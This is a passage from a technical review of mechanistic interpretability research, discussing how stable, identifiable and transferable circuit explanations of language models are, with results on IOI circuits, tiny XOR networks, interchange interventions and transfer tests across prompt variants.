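| wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
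| random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Standardising the metric helped most, but no single choice solved the problem. The random sample of prompts made almost no difference. This is compatible with the bootstrap results, because these statements are too coarse to be affected by a few changed edges, and the other six choices could still vary.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The usable circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with 33% at the minimum and 27% at the maximum. The overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit is at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all the edges of the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% between Mahale's circuits is therefore partly due to their different sizes.

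When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. With the original statements, the figure for circuits of equal size was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random sets of edges. Lower figures mean greater stability, so the circuits found by the search were more consistent than random sets, although the results for individual sizes are less simple.

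| Edges in the circuit | Usable specifications | Disagreement: discovered circuits | Disagreement: random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always produces the same statement. The discovered circuits were more stable than random ones up to 200 edges and less stable from 500 to 2,000. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, also all produced the same statement. Excluding them would considerably raise the average share of equal-size pairs that produce different statements, to about 45%.

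The study has a single author, Mahale, and covers one model and one task. A replication in Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared. The mapping from circuits to statements is also crude. Two circuits with almost the same edges can receive different statements if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and two with no edges in common can receive the same statement. The choice of boundaries between the size classes matters little, since overall disagreement stayed between 70% and 77% when they were changed.

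A more serious problem is that the rule for choosing a circuit's size rejected specifications unevenly. It rejected 52.3% of them overall. Among those that used comprehensiveness, which scores the effect of removing the circuit, it rejected 0.3%, compared with 78% of those that used sufficiency, which scores the circuit on its own. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the usable results instead of the planned 25%.

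Many of the remaining circuits also performed poorly. The smallest ones were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. This also weakens Mahale's reply to the objection that different circuits may implement the same computation. Mahale argues that the circuits succeed on different prompts, with hardly more agreement than chance, but the same would be true of circuits that guess.

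The study gives every combination equal weight, whereas a careful analyst would discard a circuit that could not do the task. The 73.2% is therefore evidence of how much conclusions can vary across the available settings, and probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. Mahale calls it a lower bound because the experiment left out other defensible methods, such as optimal ablation. But adding methods that agree with each other could instead reduce the average disagreement.

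### Reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, then report the average overlap and how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. For circuits of equal size, fewer than about one edge in nine may then differ. This threshold is strict for small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of only 0.75. In the paper's own bootstrap experiments, only the single-edge circuit would pass.

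Researchers need to report faithfulness as well as overlap because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same edges for every task would have a perfect overlap score of 1. They should also compare the overlap with that of random circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* asks researchers to report this baseline, along with the scoring rule, the cut-off and the rule for breaking ties.

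Instead of a single circuit, researchers could also publish how often each edge appears across repeated analyses. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small, found with many different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The edge from MLP 10 to the output was in 92% of the circuits, and the one from MLP 9 to MLP 10 was in 89%. Both fit the original account, in which the late MLPs make larger numbers more likely. Most of the 464 edges appeared in fewer than 30% of the circuits. Overlap scores count these rare edges the same as the common ones, so a score can be low even when the circuits share a stable set of edges.

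Mahale proposes that claims other people have to rely on come with a list of every defensible setting, a citation for each, and the share of settings that support the most common statement. Regulators would choose a minimum share in advance, and would not have to decide which setting is correct. The IOI statement reached 41.1%, well short of the 80% required by the study's most lenient standard. But whoever makes the list can raise the share by leaving out settings that don't support the statement, so the list would need independent review.

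Repeating the search on 100 samples is affordable with EAP-IG but much more expensive with ACDC, which is slow even for a single search.

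## Whether more than one explanation can pass the tests

Even if every search returned the same circuit, others that no search found might pass the same tests. An explanation also has to identify where in the network the computation happens and describe what it computes. A list of heads and edges gives only the location. A description of the computation would add, for example, that one head detects a repeated name and another copies the remaining name.

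Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the usual criteria single out one answer to either question. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity that the data could in principle determine. Explanations are non-identifiable when several incompatible ones satisfy the same criteria. Two explanations are incompatible in this sense if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. More prompts of the same kind reduce sampling noise but don't solve this problem.

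### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a very small model. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so it always equals $X$. Ablating a node sets it to 0.

| Circuit | Output when $X=1$ | Output when $X=0$ but the researcher sets A to 1 | Output when $X=0$ but the researcher sets B to 1 |
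|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, node A alone, node B alone and the two together all match the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. No rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them doesn't change the model.

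Setting single nodes does distinguish the circuits. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1 but circuit B still outputs 0. Suppose a share $w$ of the tests set A to 1, and $X$ equals 1 with probability $p$. Circuit B then has an error of at least $w(1-p)$, for example 10% if $w$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.5. The same reasoning rules out circuit A. Only the pair matches the model on every test, so the extra interventions favor the circuit that failed the minimality test.

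The proof treats leaving a node out of a circuit as a prediction that changing the node has no effect. A researcher who claims only that A is sufficient does not make that prediction. A completeness test would also reject A, because B would still do the task if A were removed. The example is therefore an objection to relying on faithfulness and minimality alone.

### Enumerating every explanation of a tiny network

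Méloux and colleagues studied how many explanations can fit a trained network, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One network was a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if its two inputs differ. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own, and 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

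They then interpreted the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation counted as valid if the gates' values were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, and there were 45,543 in total.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

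These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A perfect circuit with an unnecessary connection added counts as a second circuit. A circuit also needs only four right answers to be perfect, because XOR has four inputs. Some interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. For a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them agree about every hidden neuron and differ only in how the output combines the last two, called $c$ and $d$ here.

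| Input | $c$ | $d$ | Interpretation 1: NOT $c$ | Interpretation 2: $d$ AND NOT $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No input produces the last row, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish the two interpretations. But a researcher could create that row by running the network on 1, 1 and replacing $c$ with its value from a run on 0, 1. The result would show that at least one of the interpretations is wrong.

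Méloux and colleagues also looked for multiple explanations in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 faithful circuits in its final layers. Those layers are a small part of the network, with at most three neurons each, so the result doesn't show how many explanations there are for the rest.

### Testing what the parts compute

Replacing one internal value with its value from another run, as in the example of $c$ and $d$, is called an interchange intervention. It tests a claim about what the parts compute. The researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and decides which neurons represent each of its variables. She runs the network on one input, the base, but gives the chosen neurons their values from another input, the source. She makes the same change in the algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree. The score for a variable is the interchange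 intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{algorithm}(b,s)=\text{network}(b,s)\big]$$

The sum covers every pair of base $b$ and source $s$ among the $n$ possible inputs, which gives 16 pairs for XOR. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the first XOR network and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 assignments of variables to neurons with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

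An invented network shows how more than one explanation can pass the tests. Its first layer copies the inputs $a$ and $b$ and has a third neuron, $N$, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Its second layer computes $R=a\text{ AND }N$ and $S=b\text{ AND }N$, and the output is $R\text{ OR }S$.

| Algorithm | Variables | Neurons that represent them |
|---|---|---|
| At least one input is 1, but not both | "at least one"; "not both" | the copies of $a$ and $b$ together; $N$ |
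| Only the first input is 1, or only the second | "only the first"; "only the second" | $R$; $S$ |

Suppose the base is 0, 0 and the source is 1, 1, and the researcher swaps "at least one". The first algorithm then has both "at least one" and "not both" true, so it predicts 1, although the right answer for both the base and the source is 0. In the network, the copies of $a$ and $b$ become 1 while $N$ stays at 1, so the network also outputs 1. The first algorithm correctly predicts the network's output for every other pair of base and source, and the second algorithm does the same for swaps of its own variables.

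Both algorithms pass because the researcher tests each one separately, on neurons chosen to suit it, and neither has to account for the neurons it leaves out. In this network they need not conflict, since they describe successive layers of one computation. Under the definition used by Méloux and colleagues, they would still be incompatible.

Researchers can also have too much freedom in choosing neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that if the rules linking neurons to variables are flexible enough, an algorithm the network does not implement can still score well. It cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can produce explanations even for networks with random weights.

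Causal scrubbing, in contrast, makes only replacements that should leave performance unchanged if the explanation is right. According to the first algorithm, the copies of $a$ and $b$ matter only because they show whether at least one input is 1, so on the input 0, 1 the researcher may give them their values from 1, 1. She may also replace $N$ with its value from any run with the same answer to "not both".

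The first algorithm passes if she always replaces the two copies together. If she replaces them separately, she could take the copy of $a$ from the input 0, 1 and the copy of $b$ from the input 1, 0. Both copies would then be 0, and the network would output 0 instead of 1. Whether the algorithm passes therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides the network.

An explanation with almost no content can also pass causal scrubbing. If it describes every component as depending on the exact input, no two different inputs count as equivalent, so the researcher has nothing to replace. Passing is informative only if the explanation allowed many replacements that could have harmed the output.

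### Different circuits for the same language task

Tiny networks trained on logic gates may be unusual. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They started from a method that learns which edges to keep by minimising a loss. The loss rewards circuits that do the task, have few edges and leave a complement that cannot do it. After finding one circuit, $R$, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

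$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, $l_e$ is a number the method learns for each edge, and $\sigma$ converts $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1 that is high if the new circuit is likely to keep the edge.

| IOI circuit | Edges | Accuracy (100% is best) | Accuracy of the complement (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
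| First | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The overlap in nodes is 64%, but each circuit uses about 70% of all nodes, so chance would give about 54%. On eight other tasks, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

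These pairs are clear evidence that accuracy and size do not determine a circuit's edges, but weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. The two IOI circuits share 96 edges. Removing the first circuit leaves the rest of the second in place, yet the remaining model does no better than guessing. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, like B in the two-pathway model, the remaining model should still do the task. Either both circuits rely on some of the shared edges, or edges outside both circuits interfere.

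Other results in the paper suggest that shared edges matter. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, whereas chance would produce none. A circuit of 11 edges built from the intersection of repeated searches was over 90% accurate, and a chain of three edges scored 86.7%. Removing those three edges from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no IOI circuit above 80% accuracy.

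They nevertheless argue that the chain is not essential. Removing any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd for a chain, since cutting any link should break it. They also found accurate circuits without the chain when they separated prompts that name the right answer first from those that name it second. But this makes the task easier, because a circuit given only one order could copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name occurs twice.

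The chain may not reflect how the intact model works. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name mover heads, and then to the output. In the three-edge circuit, this head receives no query or key signals, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this is how the circuit works, zero ablation has caused the head to favor the answer it suppresses in the intact model.

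The choice of ablation also affected how much circuits varied. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. With resample ablation, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges and had only 302 in common.

### What the existence theorem assumes

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect circuits with little overlap. Their theorem has four main premises:

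1. Removing an edge only removes its contribution to the residual stream. (This ignores layer normalisation.)
2. On the task's prompts, the edges affect the logits in an approximately linear way, so a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its edges' effects.
3. The model's top answer leads every other answer by at least $\gamma$, and the circuits' logits stay within $\gamma/2$ of the model's.
4. Two sets of edges with little overlap have almost the same total effect.

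The two sets then give the same answers as the model. This conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise already assumes that both circuits are close to the model. The fourth premise only implies that the circuits are close to each other, so without the third they could be equally wrong.

Chen, Jin and colleagues defend the fourth premise with a counting argument. They divide the possible effects on the logits into small bins. If circuits sufficiently outnumber bins, at least one bin must contain two circuits with little overlap. But each extra prompt multiplies the number of bins. They count each head or MLP as a single edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and $2^{156}$ possible circuits. Even with one score per prompt and only two bins per score, 156 prompts would give as many bins as circuits. Counting edges more finely would raise this limit, but the theorem as stated does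 not explain circuits that work on thousands of prompts, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers also use small groups of neurons to explain individual answers. The AI company Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. Yavuz responded in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) by asking how much of such a group is necessary. He selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, rather than using Goodfire's, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

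His main experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with the ones they had on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He then checked whether the model preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba".

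| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions on which two non-overlapping subsets each did so | Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 neurons |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed the preferred answer. Selected groups reliably changed it, but often only a few of their neurons were needed.

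Non-overlapping alternatives were more common when the right answer's logit was only slightly higher than the intermediate answer's. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead of less than 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data. Part of the pattern also arises because a larger lead usually takes more neurons to overcome, and two non-overlapping subsets of seven or more cannot fit in a group of 12.

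In the two-pathway model, either pathway can preserve the answer, whereas here changing either subset of neurons is enough to lose it. This can happen when many neurons each contribute a little to the answer, so it isn't evidence of two complete mechanisms.

Yavuz also tested whether the groups worked on other questions. When he reworded a question, the subsets with the largest effects stayed almost the same (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). On unrelated two-step questions, the same neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question (a reduction above 100% puts another answer ahead).

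A group of neurons whose effect carries over to new questions may still carry no information about the content of those questions. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons' values hardly varied between questions, so they probably supplied a constant that the model needed, not information about a particular city. Comparing the group with random neurons would not have shown which of the two it supplied.

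### The argument against faithfulness as evidence

The examples support an argument against treating a faithful circuit as the mechanism behind a behaviour:

1. Calling a circuit the mechanism implies that incompatible explanations of the same behaviour are wrong.
2. A test result supports one explanation over another only if the other was less likely to produce that result.
3. Incompatible explanations can be equally faithful, and sometimes equally small.
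4. A high faithfulness score therefore does not support a circuit over those rivals.

Failing a faithfulness test still counts against a circuit, and in GPT-2 small almost any random circuit of similar size fails. But more than one circuit can pass, and a researcher who stops after one search will usually see only one of them.

One reply rejects the first premise and takes the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour, so it does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over whether one method activates pathways that are dormant in the intact model. The method's defenders answered in part that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and manipulation. Classical mechanics also has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities.

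But those formulations make the same predictions about every experiment, whereas circuits A and B give different predictions when someone changes one node. Similarly, Drori's pruned circuits did well on the prompts used to find them but failed on pairs of same-gender names. Someone who takes the pragmatic view still has to state which predictions matter and test them.

Others accept that several circuits work and treat this as a fact about the model. In the two-pathway model, either pathway suffices, so an explanation that named only pathway A would be incomplete. Backup heads and OR-like connections suggest that trained language models also contain some redundancy. This reply explains the two IOI circuits less well, because neither seems to work once the other is removed.

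A third reply is that stricter tests would leave fewer competing explanations. Chen, Jin and colleagues provide some evidence for this, although they use it to argue that the apparent stability of circuits is misleading. They ran EdgePruning repeatedly with two objectives, one that rewarded only the right answer and one that required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

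| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | right answer | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| IOI | all probabilities | 0.34 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | right answer | 0.11 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | all probabilities | 0.34 | 88.3% |

Matching the whole output made the circuits much more alike, though some pairs still shared only about a third of their edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues object that this objective keeps edges unrelated to the task. That is a flaw only if the researcher wants to explain how the model gets the answer right, rather than everything it does on those prompts.

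Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but more than one may remain. In the two-pathway model, the researcher knows which nodes to change to separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding such interventions in a large network as an open problem. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish, rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

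## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts of the same task

Most circuit studies generate their prompts from a few templates. A circuit found on such prompts may depend on features of the template, such as the order of the names in IOI, and testing it with new names would not reveal that dependence. Many of Drori's pruned circuits were similarly limited and failed when both names had the same gender.

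### Moving a circuit to another variant

A transfer test checks for this problem directly. The researcher writes two variants of a task, $i$ and $j$, and finds a circuit on each. She then runs both circuits on prompts from variant $j$ and subtracts:

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

$D_j$ is the set of prompts for one variant of the task, $C_j$ is the native circuit found on that variant, and $C_i$ is the circuit transferred from the other variant. The score $f$ is the rescaled faithfulness used in MIB, where 100% means the circuit matches the whole model. A large shortfall $\Delta$ means the transferred circuit lacks something the native one has.

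Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied this test to 32 variants of four tasks. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do well enough. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, and each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

| Task | Example | What the variants change |
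|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | order of the names, a third person, an extra sentence, passive voice, "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names |
| Entity binding | a list of objects and the boxes they are in, followed by "Box D contains the" | number of boxes, position of the box in question, punctuation, colours instead of letters |
| Addition | "10 + 50 =" | a third number, questions in words |
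| Sequence completion | a repeated list of names that stops before the last one | how far back the model must look to identify the pattern |

When testing whether a circuit transfers to another variant of a task, it is fairer to compare it with the circuit found for that variant than with its own score on the original variant. In Qwen, the circuit for two boxes scored 82% on prompts with three boxes, while the circuit for three boxes scored only 41%. The two-box circuit's drop from 111% on its own prompts therefore does not by itself show a failure to transfer.

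Some shortfalls will arise by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how large these could be, Rai and colleagues took two bootstrap samples of each test set and compared the native circuit's scores on them. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences, typically about 6 percentage points, as the noise floor. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the noise floor for both variants.

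Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In IOI, for example, they transferred in only one direction between prompts that differed in the order of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that begin "When John and Mary" scored 55% on prompts that begin "When Mary and John", close to the 59% scored by the circuit found on those prompts. The "When Mary and John" circuit scored only 52% on the "When John and Mary" prompts, where the circuit found on them scored 85%.

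Rai and colleagues treat only the seven two-way failures, in which neither circuit works on the other's variant, as evidence that the model may use different mechanisms. If one circuit works on both variants, the model could be using the same mechanism for both, and the narrower circuit may leave out part of it. The largest of the seven shortfalls was in Qwen, on prompts that list eight boxes and ask about one.

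| Circuit found on questions about | Score on questions about the third box | Score on questions about the eighth box |
|---|---|---|
| the third box | 108% | 39% |
| the eighth box | 96% | 93% |

The circuit for the third box clearly fails on the eighth. The circuit for the eighth box also counts as failing on the third, because 96% is 12 points below 108%, but 96% is closer than 108% to the whole model's score. The circuit for the eighth box therefore works for both positions, and this pair is weak evidence for two mechanisms. Replacing names with letters gives stronger evidence, since transfer failed in both directions in all three models. One likely reason is that these prompts end with the word "Person", so the model could look up what followed "Person" earlier in the sentence.

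The native circuit is also an imperfect standard. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from the "John and Mary" prompts beat the native circuit on four of the six other IOI variants. On the variant with an extra sentence, for example, it scored 89% and the native circuit scored 56%. The noise floor does not account for this, because it was measured by redrawing the test prompts, not by repeating the search. Some failures may therefore result from a poor search, even if the model processes both variants the same way.

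### Letting the data group the prompts

A set of prompts can also be too broad. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two different tasks and ran an ordinary circuit search on the mixture. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sequence completion scored −47% on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 24% on sequence completion. A search on equal numbers of both kinds of prompt gave one circuit that scored 63% on each task. Of its edges, 98% were in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was largely a combination of the two. Direct ablation of each edge gave a similar result. With EAP, mixing didn't produce a combined circuit in two of nine combinations of model and tasks. When it does produce one, a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit contains more than one mechanism.

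The same could happen within a single task if the model handles some of its prompts differently. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts by how the model processes them, instead of by task:

1. Estimate the importance of every edge for each prompt separately.
2. Compress each prompt's list of scores to a few numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar ones.
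3. Find a separate circuit for each group.

Applied to a mixture of tasks in GPT-2 small, this method produced seven groups, each containing only one task. It also separated IOI prompts with two people, three people and letters. With 5% of the edges, the new circuits had a faithfulness of 86%, compared with 64% for a single circuit.

That comparison is not quite fair, because each prompt's score comes from whichever of the seven circuits does best on it. Circuits from randomly formed groups had the same advantage and scored almost as well. The better evidence is that each circuit from the proposed method worked on its own task and scored close to zero on the others, while the circuits from random groups worked about equally well on all the tasks.

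Separating different tasks is fairly easy, since their prompts use different words and sentence forms. A harder test would use prompts that look alike but that the model is known to process differently. Grouping the prompts also depends on importance scores for single prompts, which Méloux and colleagues found vary widely. Researchers would still need to work out what the prompts in each group have in common, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

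### Different edges, same function

Unlike transfer tests, which compare what circuits do, overlap measures how similar their edges are. Rai and colleagues found that the mean overlap between circuits for different variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 across tasks, models and kinds of change, compared with 0.026 for two random circuits of the same size. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so part of the difference between variants' circuits comes from the search. Two pairs of variants in Llama had almost the same overlap but very different results on the transfer test.

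| Pair of variants | Overlap | First variant: native, transferred | Second variant: native, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers; adding three | 0.36 | 93%, 93% | 90%, 90% |
| IOI with names; IOI with letters | 0.38 | 90%, 79% | 92%, 78% |

The two addition circuits are interchangeable on this measure, although they share about a third of their edges. Edge overlap alone would not distinguish them from the IOI circuits, which are not interchangeable.

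*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by changing the words in the prompts but not the task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The study used four sets of prompts, each at a different level of word frequency, so that all the words in a prompt are about equally common in the model's training text. It also used a control set with a natural mixture of frequencies, and ran ACDC three times on each set.

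Circuits for different frequencies contained different edges, but so did circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits for different frequencies and 0.385 between circuits for the same frequency. Across all five models, the gap between these two figures ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 and was statistically reliable in each. Frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC keeps, but far less than repeating the search does.

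The study then compared the circuits' functions. It ran each circuit on the test prompts from another search at the same frequency. Each circuit's accuracy was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own test prompts, even though in the largest model only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches. The study also tested only the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets of prompts. In the four larger models, these edges did almost as well as the full circuits.

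Circuits transferred less evenly between common and rarer words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. By Rai and colleagues' standard, this would probably count as a one-way failure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation. In that experiment, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the circuits for common words transferred better in four of the five models.

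A further experiment replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt at another frequency, and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts had the same frequency. This shows that later layers read the stream in the same way at different frequencies, but not that earlier layers computed it in the same way, because the inserted stream may already have contained the answer.

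To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed differences that were small or appeared only at particular token positions.

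Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a circuit search has failed or that a model uses several mechanisms. Mahale's IOI circuits, in contrast, succeeded on different prompts, but that study mainly varied the settings of the analysis and included many circuits that performed no better than chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a fixed method and varied the words, and its circuits were mostly accurate.

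The results on individual prompts may conflict less than they seem to. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and two circuits with equal accuracies in that range would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if they erred independently. This agreement therefore doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts.

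### Looking for the worst prompts

An average over prompts can also hide a small set on which the circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for such cases in the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. It measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output and its model's output on a million random pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, where lower is better. For IOI and Docstring, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations above the mean. Greater-Than did best, since its highest divergence was much lower than the other two circuits' and closer to its own mean.

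Five standard deviations is less surprising than it sounds in a sample this large, because the highest of a million values from a normal distribution would typically be almost that far above the mean. The kind of failure matters more, so the study also compared the three most likely outputs of the circuit and the model for the ten worst pairs in each task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says the study shows that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some types of harmless input. Systematic failures, unlike scattered errors, suggest that the circuit lacks something the model uses for those inputs.

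Random sampling finds only failures that the prompt generator can produce. A more direct approach is to write prompts on which the published explanation should give the wrong answer or no answer. One of Rai and colleagues' IOI variants does this by inserting "Mary was talking on the phone" just before "John gave a drink to", although they added the sentence only to make the task harder. Both names now occur twice, so the published algorithm, which suppresses the repeated name, has no clear way to choose between them.

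GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from about 99% on ordinary prompts to 68% on these. Qwen and Llama still got almost all of them right, so the published algorithm can't be the only way a language model does this task. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary prompts scored 61%, slightly above the native circuit's 56%. The same edges therefore remain useful on prompts that the published description doesn't cover, so the edges in a circuit can generalise better than the explanation of how they work.

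There are two reasons for caution. First, the circuit consists of about 1,600 edges chosen by EAP-IG, not the 26 heads of the hand-built circuit. Second, the score measures the change from a corrupted prompt in which a third name replaces the last "John". That prompt repeats only "Mary", so the published algorithm would favour "John". Part of the 61% could come from that preference disappearing in the clean prompt, without any new mechanism.

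Other evidence suggests that the IOI mechanism varies between templates. Franco and colleagues (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the circuits fell into families that matched the templates. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, their results showed that a name mover head could keep its general role while carrying quite different signals in different templates. A researcher who checked only whether the same heads appeared would miss this difference in signals.

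### Stability as a sign of how well the model generalises

Differences between circuits may also be informative about the model. If a model uses one method for a whole task, it should be more likely to succeed on unfamiliar cases than if it uses a different method for each kind of case. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. Instead of choosing which edges to keep, he gives every edge a score for each subtask $s$:

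$$c_s(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[L(M_{-e}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

$M_{-e}$ is the model with edge $e$ ablated, and $L$ measures performance, so $c_s(e)$ is the average effect of ablating the edge on performance. Sun ranks the edges for each subtask and calculates how strongly the rankings correlate, where 1 means identical rankings. A model is stable on the task if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds a chosen level. If the task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average correlation.

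In one experiment, Sun gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. Each of the 64 combinations of lengths was a subtask. Sun linked subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second. Swapping the lengths changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although a model that had fully learned that order does not matter in addition should treat both kinds of problem alike.

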